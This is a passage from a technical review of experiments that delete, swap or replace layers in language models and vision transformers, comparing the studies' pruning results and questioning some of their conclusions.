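They tested the last stage by running blocks of five neighbouring layers twice. Repeating layers in the later half made the final predictions more confident, and repeating those at 80–90% of the depth also improved some benchmark scores. The effect was much milder than in the copying test, perhaps because repeating layers, unlike copying, leaves every original layer in place.

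The stages are a hypothesis to explain the depth profile. Deletion alone can't confirm them, since removing a layer may badly hurt performance simply because that layer adds a large vector. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that stages can overlap within one layer, and that different tokens may go through the stages differently. The NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the fourth stage "residual calibration" and presents the scheme as a hypothesis, whereas the earlier 2025 revision called it a framework.

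Much of the scheme also applies only to text, since image patches are not pieces of words and have no next token to predict. If the first and last layers of vision models are also fragile, the explanation must be at least partly different.

### What "interchangeable" can mean

Papers on pruning and merging often call layers interchangeable or redundant without specifying the test. Garcia compared replacement and exchange on the same models, using KL divergence. Either layer can replace the other, so Garcia tested both directions and counted the worse result.

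GPT-2-Medium seems at first to have many interchangeable layers. Garcia tested all 276 pairs by replacing one layer with the other, and calls a pair similar if the divergence stays below 0.10. By this measure, 98 pairs were similar, including 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbours. The closest pair was layers 4 and 5, at 0.036. The exception was layers 0 and 1, at 2.60, which is consistent with the first layer being fragile. The paper is inconsistent about the last layer, because it also states that every pair with layer 23 exceeds 2.0, which would make layers 22 and 23 a second exception.

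Even layers 4 and 5 are interchangeable only in a limited sense. Merging them by averaging their weights raised perplexity by 677%, while deleting layer 5 raised it by only 5.1%. The two layers have similar effects on the output but different weights, and averaging those weights doesn't reproduce the effect of either layer.

In Qwen3-8B, replacement and exchange disagree more sharply. Among 102 pairs of layers at most three places apart, none came below 0.10 under replacement, but 18 did under exchange. The order of these layers matters little, yet none can stand in for another. Garcia then used each measure to choose layers to delete, and did the same for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the resulting increases in perplexity:

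| Model | Layers deleted | Chosen by exchange | Chosen by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 2.5% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 45.4% | 116.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 85.0% | 84.7% |

On Qwen3-8B, the exchange measure selected layers 15 to 20, near the centre, while the replacement measure selected layers 25 to 32. On Llama-3.1-8B the two measures again selected different layers, around 25 and around 10, but deleting either group raised perplexity by the same amount. Deleting three layers picked at random (14, 19 and 22) raised it by 40.4%, so neither measure helped much on this model. Deleting layers 2, 3 and 5 raised it by 490%, so avoiding the early layers mattered far more than which later layers were deleted.

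Garcia concludes that anyone planning to remove layers should run both tests on the model in question. Across all the pairs tested in Qwen3-8B, replacement distance tracked the damage from deletion more closely than exchange distance did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62, so the results don't show that exchange is the better guide in general. Replacement distance did poorly in the table because of the few layers it ranked as safest to delete. For GPT-2-Medium, Garcia reports a correlation of −0.23 between replacement distance and the damage from deletion and reads it as support for the method, but taken at face value, the negative sign means that deleting layers in closer pairs did slightly more damage.

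The gap between the tests grows during training. In Pythia-1.4B, the divergence under replacement exceeded that under exchange by 0.03 on average before training and by 0.40 at the end. A few pairs account for much of the final gap, since the median was only 0.07. Garcia also trained matched models with absolute position encoding, as in GPT-2, and rotary position encoding, as in Qwen, and found no clear difference in the gap. Training seems to give some layers functions that their neighbours can't perform, even where the order of the two remains flexible.

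"Interchangeable" can therefore mean that two layers can swap places, that one can substitute for the other, that either can be removed, or that their weights can be merged into one layer. Evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the rest. Sun and colleagues found that, among the single-pass variants they tested on Llama2-7B, shuffling the middle layers did the least damage and copying did the most. Their result shows the same distinction between order and substitution on a larger scale.

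### Removing only attention or only the MLP

Whether it is better to shrink a language model by removing whole layers or individual attention and MLP sublayers depends on the model's size. According to Sun and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in *Shortened LLaMA* (2024) that in models above about 5 billion parameters, removing sublayers preserved more accuracy on tasks than removing whole layers, but gave worse perplexity. In smaller models, removing whole layers worked better. Sun and colleagues contrast this with vision transformers, where Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that removing MLPs did less damage than removing whole layers.

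The size threshold compares sublayers with whole layers and doesn't rank attention against the MLP, but Lad and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on that ranking. They swapped neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B and compared what each sublayer wrote into the residual stream before and after the swap. In the later half of GPT-2 XL, a moved attention sublayer wrote much the same output as the one it replaced, but in Pythia 1.4B the two outputs were almost unrelated. The later MLPs were specialized in both models. After a swap, each still wrote roughly what it had written in its original position, which had little in common with its neighbour's output.

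Late attention sublayers should therefore be easier to remove than late MLPs in GPT-2 XL, but not necessarily in Pythia. Lad and colleagues deleted only whole layers, so they did not test this. Similar outputs also do not guarantee that a sublayer can be removed, because two sublayers that write the same vector may both be needed to make it long enough.

### Normalization before or after the sublayer

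In the transformer blocks described so far, normalization comes before each sublayer, an arrangement called pre-norm. The original BERT uses post-norm, which normalizes the stream after each addition:

a = LN(x + Attn(x))

output = LN(a + MLP(a))

In a post-norm block, each normalization rescales the old content together with the new, so x no longer reaches the output unchanged. Suppose every sublayer adds a vector as long as the stream and at right angles to it, and normalization then restores the original length. Each sublayer shrinks the older content by a factor of √2, so each block, with its two sublayers, halves it. After 12 blocks, 1/4,096 of the original input's length remains. With pre-norm, after 24 additions as long as the input, again at right angles to the stream, the stream is five times as long as the input.

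Deleting a pre-norm block leaves the size of the earlier terms unchanged. In the post-norm example, deleting a block also removes the step that halves everything before it, so the earlier content is twice as large as it would normally be relative to what the next block adds. Later blocks then receive an input that lacks the deleted block's contribution and combines the rest in the wrong proportions. The effect is weaker in real networks because they have learned scaling and their blocks make smaller contributions.

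Zhang and He (2020), in *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, compared pre-norm and post-norm BERT. They kept each layer with a probability of one half during training. Post-norm BERT became much worse, and its training diverged at a higher learning rate, while pre-norm BERT ended with only a slightly higher validation loss. As training went on, the upper pre-norm layers changed their input less and less, which Zhang and He interpret as the gradual refinement that Greff and colleagues described in ResNets. The post-norm layers continued to make large changes.

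Zhang and He dropped layers during training, so their result shows how well a network learns with missing layers and is only indirect evidence of how well a trained network works after losing one. Post-norm doesn't rule out tolerance to skipped layers after training. Standard BERT-Large uses post-norm, and its scores fell gradually when Sun and colleagues skipped its middle layers, although fine-tuning may have helped it adapt.

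With pre-norm, the stream grows longer with depth and later sublayers write longer vectors into it, as Lawson and Aitchison (2025) note in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*. Because a sublayer reads a normalized input, the length of what it writes doesn't depend directly on the length of the stream. A late layer moved to an early position may therefore write a vector much larger than the stream there, while an early layer moved to a late position may have hardly any effect. Exchanging neighbours avoids most of this mismatch, which is another reason why the effects are mild. The same growth could help explain why the first layer is fragile, since it writes to the stream when the stream is shortest.

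Lawson and Aitchison trained 12-layer language models that learned to skip a variable number of middle layers for each token. They normalized each sublayer's output as well as its input so that late layers could work with the output of early ones. For the same amount of computation, these models predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers. Although trained networks can tolerate losing middle layers, learning to skip them did not make the models more efficient, at least at this scale.

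The original vision transformer and GPT-2 both use pre-norm. If their depth profiles differ, the placement of normalization can't be the reason.

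## Deleting blocks from the first vision transformers

In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran the deletion test on vision transformers. One of them, Andreas Veit, had led the ResNet experiments five years earlier. Most of their paper compares how well intact vision transformers and ResNets handle corrupted, rotated or deliberately manipulated images. They tried deleting blocks after noticing that many of the later ones produced highly correlated representations and might therefore be redundant.

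### Twelve models and three kinds of deletion

The study covers ViT-Base, which has 12 blocks, and ViT-Large, which has 24. Each comes with patches of either 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 pixels, and a suffix gives the patch width, as in ViT-Base/16. Most models take images of 384 × 384 pixels, which gives 576 patch tokens with the smaller patches and 144 with the larger ones.

Each of these four versions comes in three variants, each pretrained on a different dataset: ILSVRC-2012 (also called ImageNet-1K), with 1.28 million training images; the larger ImageNet-21k; or JFT-300M, with about 300 million images. All twelve models were then fine-tuned on ILSVRC-2012.

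Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed a whole block, only its attention sublayer or only its MLP from a trained model. They then measured top-1 accuracy on ILSVRC-2012 without retraining anything, including the head. They did not exchange, replace or shuffle blocks, so the study provides no direct evidence about order. They also tested the intact models on corrupted and unusual images, but tested the altered models only on the standard test images. A deletion that barely changes accuracy on the standard images might still make a model worse at recognizing blurred or noisy pictures.

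### Removing one block

Bhojanapalli and colleagues report that, apart from the first block, they could remove any single block, attention sublayer or MLP without substantially reducing accuracy. They note that this is in line with the results for ResNets. The larger models and those pretrained only on ILSVRC-2012 lost the least accuracy.

They don't define "substantially", and they plot the results without listing the values. The vertical axis runs from 45% to 90%, so a loss of two percentage points takes up less than a twentieth of its height, and any result below 45% falls outside the plot. Readers can tell a harmless deletion from a disastrous one in such plots, but it is harder to compare one middle block with another.

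Only the first block receives patch tokens that carry no information about one another. Without it, the second block receives these tokens directly, which never happened in training. The language models were also most sensitive at the start, as was the ten-block ResNet of constant shape that Jastrzębski and colleagues tested.

Gradient measurements agree with the deletion results. *First Attentions Last* (2025) compares the size of the loss gradient at the output of each attention sublayer in ViT-Base, which indicates how much a small change there would affect the loss. The gradient is largest at the first sublayer, although that sublayer stands out less than it does in language models.

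*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) tests ViT-Large and DeiT-Base by setting a random share of the features entering one block to zero. Zeroing 25% or 50% of the features lowers accuracy by about the same amount at any depth. Differences between blocks appear only at higher shares, and which blocks matter most depends on the model. This test may not give the same depth profile as skipping blocks, because zeroing features damages the residual stream itself, while skipping a block only leaves out what that block would have added.

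### The last block

Bhojanapalli and colleagues state that any block except the first can be removed, which implies that the last one can be too. Vision transformers would then differ from Llama2-7B, whose last few layers are fragile. But the paper doesn't discuss the last block separately, and shows the result of removing it from each model only as a point on a plot.

The last block is likely to matter because the head uses only the class token, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that this token changes fastest in the later blocks. Skipping the last block removes the token's final update, and a frozen head can't adjust to the change.

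Two later studies suggest that removing the last block can do a lot of damage. *First Attentions Last* deleted one sublayer at a time from ViT-Base and found that removing the first attention sublayer did far more damage than removing any later one except the last. The paper attributes this exception to the classifier, which takes the final block's output as input. It reports the same test on two GPT-2 models and mentions no such exception.

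In *TOAST*, Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) replaced one block at a time with a linear map fitted on 500 images. With a frozen head, replacing the last block of ViT-Base lowered its ImageNet-1K accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, from 80.3%. In ViT-Small, which also has 12 blocks but is half as wide, accuracy fell by 47 points. Of the blocks they tested in each model, replacing the last one reduced accuracy the most. When they deleted the last block of ViT-Large and refitted the head, accuracy fell only from 78.55% to 78.32%.

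A loss of 20 points is hard to reconcile with the claim that deleting the last block barely reduces accuracy. However, the two studies used different checkpoints, and using a fitted map is not the same as deleting a block. The map can even do slightly worse than deletion, as in the ViT-Large test, where it gave 78.21%. The mild result for ViT-Large could come from the model's size, the refitted head or both. For the original vision transformers, there is good evidence that deleting the first block does serious damage, but not that the models tolerate losing the last one.

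### Removing several blocks at random

In the second experiment, Bhojanapalli and colleagues always kept the first block and removed n others at random. They drew 25 sets for each n and plotted the mean accuracy, its standard error and the range from the worst set to the best. They did the same for attention sublayers and for MLPs. The plots run up to 10 removals in ViT-Base and 22 in ViT-Large, which leaves the first block and one other.

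Accuracy fell gradually as more blocks were removed. It fell quickly in the smaller models, even with few blocks removed, and less in the larger ones. The paper doesn't specify whether the models were compared with the same number of blocks removed or the same fraction of the network.

Chance also works differently at the two depths, because ViT-Base has 11 removable blocks and ViT-Large has 23:

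| Blocks removed | Possible sets, ViT-Base | Possible sets, ViT-Large | Chance that the last block is removed, ViT-Base | Chance that the last block is removed, ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 253 | 18% | 9% |
| 6 | 462 | 100,947 | 55% | 26% |
| 10 | 11 | 1,144,066 | 91% | 43% |

With ten blocks removed, ViT-Base has only 11 possible sets, so 25 draws must repeat some of them, and the plotted range is close to the true extremes. The same number of draws covers almost none of the possible sets in ViT-Large, where the plotted range may be far from the true extremes.

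The last two columns matter if removing the last block is especially harmful. Removing six blocks at random takes out the last one about twice as often in ViT-Base as in ViT-Large, which would make ViT-Base look less tolerant even if its middle blocks were just as easy to remove. Comparing the models with equal fractions of their blocks removed avoids most of this problem. When a third are removed, the chance of losing the last block is 36% in ViT-Base and 35% in ViT-Large.

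Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that vision transformers could be heavily pruned. Their averages support this more strongly for the larger models than for the smaller ones. Removing blocks at random is a harsh test of pruning, because someone pruning a model would choose the blocks carefully.

How many blocks can be deleted also depends on the task, and the experiments above tested only one. Cannistraci and colleagues deleted the last six blocks of ViT-Large and trained a new head for each dataset. Accuracy fell from 78.55% to 66.81% on ImageNet-1K, but only from 86.32% to 85.32% on CIFAR-100. The late blocks seem to add information that helps separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of them similar, but helps little with CIFAR-100's 100 classes of small pictures.

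### Larger models tolerate more

ViT-Large is both deeper and wider than ViT-Base, so the study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues can't show which difference makes it more tolerant of losing blocks. Depth alone might be enough, since losing one block does less damage if the computation is spread over more of them.

The results of Cannistraci and colleagues suggest that width also matters. They compared small and base versions of three families of vision transformer, all with 12 blocks. When they replaced a block with a linear map, the wider base version lost less accuracy at nearly every position, even though each of its blocks has more weights. Perhaps the remaining blocks of a wider model have more room to keep the same information in several forms, but neither study tested this.

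### Models pretrained on more data tolerate less

Models pretrained on large datasets lost more accuracy when blocks were missing. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that these models may use more of their capacity. They don't measure this, but the accuracies of the intact models allow a rough check. If a model pretrained on little data leaves much of its capacity unused, making it larger should not help much.

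| Pretraining data | ViT-Base/16 | ViT-Large/16 | Gain from size | ViT-Base/32 | ViT-Large/32 | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC-2012 | 77.91% | 76.50% | −1.41 | 73.37% | 71.18% | −2.19 |
| ImageNet-21k | 83.98% | 85.12% | +1.14 | 81.27% | 81.03% | −0.24 |
| JFT-300M | 84.14% | 87.13% | +2.99 | 80.72% | 84.40% | +3.68 |

The figures fit the explanation well. When trained on ILSVRC-2012 alone, the 24-block models are less accurate than the 12-block ones, so it is unsurprising that they can spare some blocks. When trained on JFT-300M, the larger models are 3 to 4 points better, so the additional capacity helps. But a gain of 3 points spread evenly over twelve additional blocks is only a quarter of a point per block, which helps explain why deleting a single block lowers the accuracy of these models only slightly too. This is only a rough guide, because a ViT-Base is trained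 at its smaller size from the start rather than made by removing half the blocks from a trained ViT-Large.

Part of the effect may come from how it is measured. ViT-Large/16 starts at 87.13% accuracy when pretrained on JFT-300M and at 76.50% when pretrained on ILSVRC-2012 alone. If deletions brought both models down to 70%, the JFT-300M model would have lost 17.1 points and the ILSVRC-2012 model 6.5. The JFT-300M model would look much less tolerant, although both altered models would be equally accurate. The paper doesn't state whether it compares the accuracy lost or the accuracy remaining.

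Bhojanapalli and colleagues also used models from earlier projects rather than training matched sets in which only the amount of data varied, so other differences between the training runs could contribute to how well the models tolerate losing blocks. A large dataset also doesn't always make a model fragile. DINOv2-Giant learned from 142 million images, yet when Viespoli and Nanni removed 8 of its 40 blocks, chosen to do little harm, its accuracy fell by less than 1% in relative terms. That model is much deeper than the original vision transformers and learned without labels, so it doesn't refute the pattern among them.

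### Removing attention hurts more than removing MLPs

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that removing attention sublayers reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of MLPs. The number of weights removed can't explain this, because in the standard design an MLP has about twice as many weights as the attention sublayer beside it.

A more likely reason is that the class token gets information about the image only through attention. Removing ten of ViT-Base's twelve attention sublayers leaves only two through which the class token can get information from the patches, and the patches exchange little information with each other. If ten MLPs are removed instead, the class token can still get information from the patches in every block, although the model loses much of its capacity to transform that information.

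Bhojanapalli and colleagues contrast this with language models, where they believe attention is easier to remove than MLPs. Their evidence is weak. They cite a 2019 paper by Michel, Levy and Neubig, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, which they say alludes to this pattern, and mention their own experiments without giving numbers. In the discussion they write that language models "might" behave in the opposite way, but in their closing summary they present the contrast as an established observation.

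The argument about the class token doesn't carry over directly to a GPT-style model. There, each position starts with its own token, which already gives some information about what might come next, so a model without most of its attention could still make crude predictions. This would fit the proposed contrast, but it wouldn't mean that attention is the less important sublayer in every language model. The layer-swapping results of Lad and colleagues suggest that which sublayer matters more differs between GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and Viespoli and Nanni found that the more redundant type of sublayer also varies among vision models.

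### Whether the sublayers of a block depend on each other

Removing single sublayers reduced accuracy less than removing whole blocks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues take this as a sign of limited co-adaptation, meaning that the attention and MLP in a block did not come to rely heavily on each other during training. If they had, removing only the attention might reduce accuracy more than removing the whole block, because the MLP's output could be harmful without it.

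The result rules out that extreme case on average, but little else. Suppose removing a block's attention lowers accuracy by 2 points and removing its MLP lowers it by 1. If the two contribute independently, removing the whole block should lower accuracy by about 3 points. If the drop is 2.2 points, the MLP adds only 0.2 points without the attention, so it depends heavily on the attention. If the drop is 6 points, each sublayer can partly make up for the loss of the other. In all three cases, removing the block lowers accuracy more than removing either sublayer, which is all that Bhojanapalli and colleagues observed.

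The comparison is also uneven, because removing n blocks takes out 2n sublayers. A fairer test would compare removing n whole blocks with removing n attention sublayers and n MLPs from different blocks. The results would show whether it matters that the removed attention sublayers and MLPs come from the same blocks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues don't report such a test. Viespoli and Nanni found that removing whole blocks from DINOv2 did less harm than removing individual sublayers, so limited co-adaptation can't be assumed for vision transformers in general.

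## Deleting blocks from DINOv2, DINOv3, DeiT and Swin

The 2021 study covered only the original vision transformer, trained on labelled images. In October 2026, Viespoli and Nanni ran deletion tests on a wider range of models:

| Model | Blocks | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | Labels, on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1K |
| DeiT-Base | 12 | Labels, on ImageNet-1K only, with strong augmentation and regularization |
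| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | No labels, on 142 million images |
| DINOv3-Large | 24 | No labels, distilled from a model with about 7 billion parameters |
| SwinV2-Base | 24, in stages of 2, 2, 18 and 2 | Labels, on ImageNet-1K |

Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

### Removing the blocks that change their input least

If a block's output is nearly the same as its input, deleting the block should do little harm. To find such blocks, Viespoli and Nanni ran 512 unlabelled images through each intact model and gave every block a score:

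score = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is a token entering the block and y is the same token leaving it. The fraction is their cosine similarity, and the average runs over all tokens and images. Viespoli and Nanni deleted the blocks with the lowest scores, meaning the highest similarity. They also scored attention and MLP sublayers separately, and in one variant ranked both kinds in a single list.

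Their published similarities show where the deletions fall. The numbering starts at 0, so the last block of ViT-Base is block 11.

| Model | Deleted first | Block that changes its input most |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 8, 7, 6, 9 | 0 (similarity 0.63) |
| DeiT-Base | 2, 3, 11, 9 | 0 (0.59) |
| DINOv2-Giant | 2 to 8, then 9 and 38 | 0 (0.94) |
| DINOv3-Large | 3, 10, 11, 9 | 23 (0.14) |
| SwinV2-Base | 13 to 20 | 0 (0.24) |

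The expendable blocks are at different depths in different models. The deleted blocks are just past the middle of ViT-Base, near the start of DINOv2 and late in SwinV2's long third stage. In every model except DINOv3, the first block changes its input most, which fits its special status in the 2021 results.

The score is weak for models whose classifier uses the class token, because that token is one of 197 in ViT-Base and barely affects the average. If a block rotated the class token by 90 degrees and left every patch token unchanged, the similarity would still be 196/197, or 0.995. The ranking also depends on the images used to compute it. When Viespoli and Nanni recomputed it on 500 other images, accuracy after deleting five blocks from DeiT-Base fell from 67.77% to 54.37%, while accuracy after deleting twelve from DINOv2 rose from 81.08% to 84.65%.

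### Accuracy with the original head

Four of the models come with a head for ImageNet-1K, so Viespoli and Nanni could delete blocks and measure accuracy without training anything. They give exact figures for three of them:

| Blocks deleted | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base | DINOv2-Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.32% | 81.81% | 86.53% |
| 1 | 73.22% | 81.37% | – |
| 2 | 59.61% | 79.19% | 86.52% |
| 3 | 36.94% | 77.45% | – |
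| 4 | 3.25% | 72.16% | 86.46% |
| 8 | – | – | 85.67% |
| 12 | – | – | 81.08% |
| 16 | – | – | 65.07% |

ViT-Base lost 7 points when a single block past the middle was deleted. This is hard to reconcile with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' claim that any single block except the first can be removed without a substantial loss. The choice of block explains part of the discrepancy, because ranking the blocks on the other images selected a different first block, and the model lost only 4 points without it. The two studies also used different ViT-Base checkpoints.

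DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base but lost less than half a point from its first deletion. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the four blocks deleted from ViT-Base are consecutive, unlike those deleted from DeiT-Base. Viespoli and Nanni also ran a test without this difference, in which they replaced four consecutive blocks in each model with a linear map, choosing the run that preserved the most accuracy. DeiT-Base kept 58.79% and ViT-Base 21.80%, so training must account for much of the gap. This result also fits the 2021 finding that models pretrained on more data tolerate deletion less, because DeiT-Base was not trained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

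In DINOv2-Giant, the twelve blocks with the highest similarity are blocks 1 to 11 and block 38. Deleting all twelve sends the output of the first block, block 0, directly to block 12. The model still classifies 81% of images correctly, so the region that tolerates deletion begins almost at the start of the network.

Viespoli and Nanni attribute DINOv2 and SwinV2's tolerance of block deletion to the models' depth. Stochastic depth is another likely cause. The training recipes for DeiT and DINOv2-Giant include it, but the smaller DINOv2 models were distilled without it. One of these, DINOv2-Base, is far less tolerant than DINOv2-Giant. When Cannistraci and colleagues deleted its block 6 and trained a new head, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.52% to 28.84%. The Base and Giant models also differ in depth and width, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of stochastic depth.

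### Stage boundaries in SwinV2

In the ResNets that Veit and colleagues tested, deleting downsampling blocks harmed performance the most. SwinV2 downsamples in separate patch-merging layers, which Viespoli and Nanni always kept, so they didn't test the effect of removing downsampling.

The similarities do give some information about the blocks next to the boundaries:

| Stage | Blocks | Similarity of first block | Similarity of last block | Highest in the stage |
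|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 0.235 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 0.637 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 4–21 | 0.811 | 0.957 | 0.986 |
| 4 | 22–23 | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.969 |

In the first three stages, the first block changes its input more than any other block in the stage. This matches Greff and colleagues' account of ResNets, in which the start of a stage forms an estimate and the later blocks refine it. The last block of the third stage is an exception, because it changes its input more than any of the nine blocks before it. The fourth stage doesn't fit the account either, but it has only two blocks.

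The first eight blocks deleted from SwinV2, blocks 13 to 20, are all late in the third stage. With the original head, accuracy began to fall after a few deletions, even though these blocks all have similarities above 0.97. Deleting attention sublayers reduced accuracy less, and the model kept 96.2% of its accuracy with eight removed.

### New heads and the fragility of DINOv3

Viespoli and Nanni then trained new linear heads for five epochs on twelve smaller datasets, including plankton, tree bark, medical and satellite images. Without blocks 6 to 9, ViT-Base scores 3.25% on ImageNet with its original head, but with new heads its average accuracy on the twelve datasets fell only from 79.31% to 77.29%. The two tests differ in their tasks as well as their heads, but the model clearly kept much useful information that its original head could no longer use.

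For DINOv2 with eight blocks deleted, the estimated median change was +0.01 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.94 to +0.61. Viespoli and Nanni had set an equivalence margin of two points in advance, so they count the pruned model as equivalent. With twelve blocks deleted, the interval was −3.58 to +1.43, which is too wide to determine whether the pruned model is equivalent.

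Some pruned models scored higher than the intact ones, mainly because five epochs were too few to train the heads properly. On the small breast cancer dataset, removing eight MLPs from DINOv2 raised accuracy from 41.67% to 85.00%. With longer training and more images, the intact model reached 91.67%.

DINOv3 became significantly worse in all twelve configurations, which combined four ways of choosing what to remove with 4, 8 or 12 removals. The estimated losses ranged from 2.8 to 56.9 points. Viespoli and Nanni hypothesize that compressing a very large teacher into this model left little spare capacity, but they tested only one distilled model.

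Part of the problem may also be the choice of components to remove. On ViT-Base and SwinV2, removing the components with the highest similarity did less damage than removing the same number at random, but on DINOv2 the difference was not significant. Viespoli and Nanni didn't run this check on DINOv3.

Its published similarities also can't all be correct. In the last block, attention scores 0.997 and the MLP 0.999, so each barely changes the direction of its input. The whole block should therefore score above 0.99, but its published similarity is 0.135. Several of DINOv2's blocks have similar inconsistencies. One possible reason is that the calculation left out the learned factors by which both models multiply each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The accuracies after removal remain valid, but the sublayers removed may not be the ones that change their input least.

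### Attention and MLP sublayers

Viespoli and Nanni ranked attention and MLP sublayers together by redundancy. Attention sublayers ranked as the most redundant in DINOv2 and SwinV2, while MLPs did in ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. In DeiT-Base, 11 of the 12 MLPs ranked as more redundant than any attention sublayer.

This claim rests on the similarity scores. The accuracy of the pruned models with new heads, averaged over the twelve datasets, points to the same sublayer every time:

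| Model | Intact | 4 attention removed | 4 MLPs removed | 8 attention removed | 8 MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 79.31% | 78.09% | 82.02% | 60.39% | 76.13% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 81.99% | 82.37% | 86.83% | 83.68% | 87.48% |
| DINOv3-Large | 84.92% | 67.59% | 80.81% | 41.42% | 55.80% |
| SwinV2-Base | 80.02% | 80.37% | 81.21% | 80.66% | 84.31% |

In all four models, removing MLPs left higher average accuracy than removing the same number of attention sublayers. Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2021. The undertrained classification heads inflate some of these averages, especially DINOv2's. With the original heads, the results are more mixed. DINOv2 kept 89.5% of its accuracy without ten MLPs and 83.7% without ten attention sublayers, but SwinV2 at first kept the most accuracy when attention sublayers were removed.

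### Whether pruning rules from language models carry over

Viespoli and Nanni adapted their method from LLM-Drop, a pruning technique for language models, and argue that its rules don't apply directly to vision. In language models, removing whole blocks was among the most harmful options, attention was consistently the most redundant sublayer, and removing MLPs caused severe damage. Ranking attention and MLP sublayers together was generally the best strategy. In vision models with their original heads, this joint ranking mainly helped SwinV2.

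Their most striking counterexample is DINOv2, which kept 98.4% of its accuracy after losing ten whole blocks, more than it kept after losing ten sublayers of either kind. But going by the published scores, the deleted blocks were numbers 2 to 10 and 38, while the deleted sublayers all came from the last ten blocks. The result may therefore only mean that deleting DINOv2's early blocks does less harm than deleting its late ones.

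Removing the attention sublayers from DINOv3's last four blocks lowered average accuracy with new heads from 84.92% to 67.59%. Removing twelve sublayers chosen using the joint ranking lowered it only to 76.62%, even though the twelve included those same four, along with one more attention sublayer and the last seven MLPs. Since accuracy was higher with the late MLPs also removed, they must produce something damaging when they run without the attention they were trained with. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found no sign of this co-adaptation in the original vision transformers.

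The evidence for a contrast with language models is strongest for the MLPs, because removing them has a relatively mild effect in the vision models. A fair test for whole blocks would remove blocks and sublayers from the same depths.

### The dispute over the last blocks

The 2021 study implied that a vision transformer can lose its last block. The full results of Cannistraci and colleagues, who replaced single blocks with linear maps, show that this depends on the model. They tested every block except block 0. With the original ImageNet heads, accuracy fell by these amounts:

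| Model | Intact accuracy | Cheapest block | Late blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 79.86% | block 4: 1.61 points | blocks 9, 10 and 11: 14.04, 23.49 and 47.00 points |
| ViT-Base | 80.31% | block 3: 1.29 points | blocks 9, 10 and 11: 11.24, 17.93 and 19.78 points |
| DeiT-Small | 77.13% | block 3: 0.86 points | 0.91 to 1.37 points |
| DeiT-Base | 80.20% | block 5: 0.82 points | blocks 8 to 11: 7.38 to 9.99 points |

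DeiT-Small has the same architecture as ViT-Small, but replacing its late blocks causes almost no loss, and the largest loss, 13.11 points, comes from replacing block 1. Cannistraci and colleagues call replaceability an intrinsic property of the architecture, but their comparison contradicts this, so training must matter too. Stochastic depth may partly explain the difference, since it usually skips late blocks more often than early ones during training.

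Both small models were tested with a fitted map instead of deletion, so that choice can't explain the difference between them. It can, however, increase or reduce the loss. With a new head, DINOv2-Base scored 73.01% when a map replaced block 6 and 28.84% when the block was deleted. That block apparently makes a large change that is almost entirely linear.

In DeiT-Base, the map seems to reduce accuracy more than deletion does. Replacing the last block with the map lowered accuracy by at least 7.38 points, but when Viespoli and Nanni deleted that block after deleting blocks 2 and 3, accuracy fell by only 1.74 points. A likely reason is that the same map is applied to all 197 tokens, so the fit depends mostly on the patches, while the classification head uses only the class token. The large losses for the late blocks of ViT-Small and ViT-Base may therefore overstate the effect of deletion.

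The head accounts for another large part of the loss. With a new head, replacing the last block of ViT-Base lowered accuracy by 9.17 points instead of 19.78. For ViT-Small, the loss fell from 47 points to between 9 and 14, depending on which of the paper's two sets of results is used. Cannistraci and colleagues also tested a CLIP model, which classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions and has no head to retrain. Replacing its last block lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.21% to 22.64%, by far the largest drop for any block they tried.

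The effect of replacing a block also depends on the new head's task. In segmentation, which labels every region of the image, replacing ViT-Small's last block lowered the score only from 0.31 to 0.30, while replacing block 1 lowered it to 0.27. Segmentation depends on the patch tokens, so the last block's small effect suggests that it works mostly on the class token.

With new heads, a network can keep nearly all of its accuracy without many of its final blocks. When Viespoli and Nanni removed 40 of DINOv2's 80 sublayers by the joint ranking, the model kept a median of 98.0% of its accuracy on the twelve datasets. According to the published scores, those 40 sublayers are the last 19 of the model's 40 blocks and two other MLPs.

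Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They trained linear classifiers at every depth of 15 intact vision models and found that classifiers on intermediate layers often did better than those on the final output, for example on simple drawings. The more corrupted the test images were, the earlier the best layer was. A new head trained on a new task may therefore lose little accuracy, or even gain some, when the late blocks are deleted.

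Fine-tuning the whole model hides even more of the damage. Cannistraci and colleagues deleted block 3 of DINOv2-Base and tested it on CIFAR-100. When they trained only a new head, the deletion lowered accuracy from 87.46% to 47.51%. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the pruned model reached 91.56% and the intact one 92.85%.

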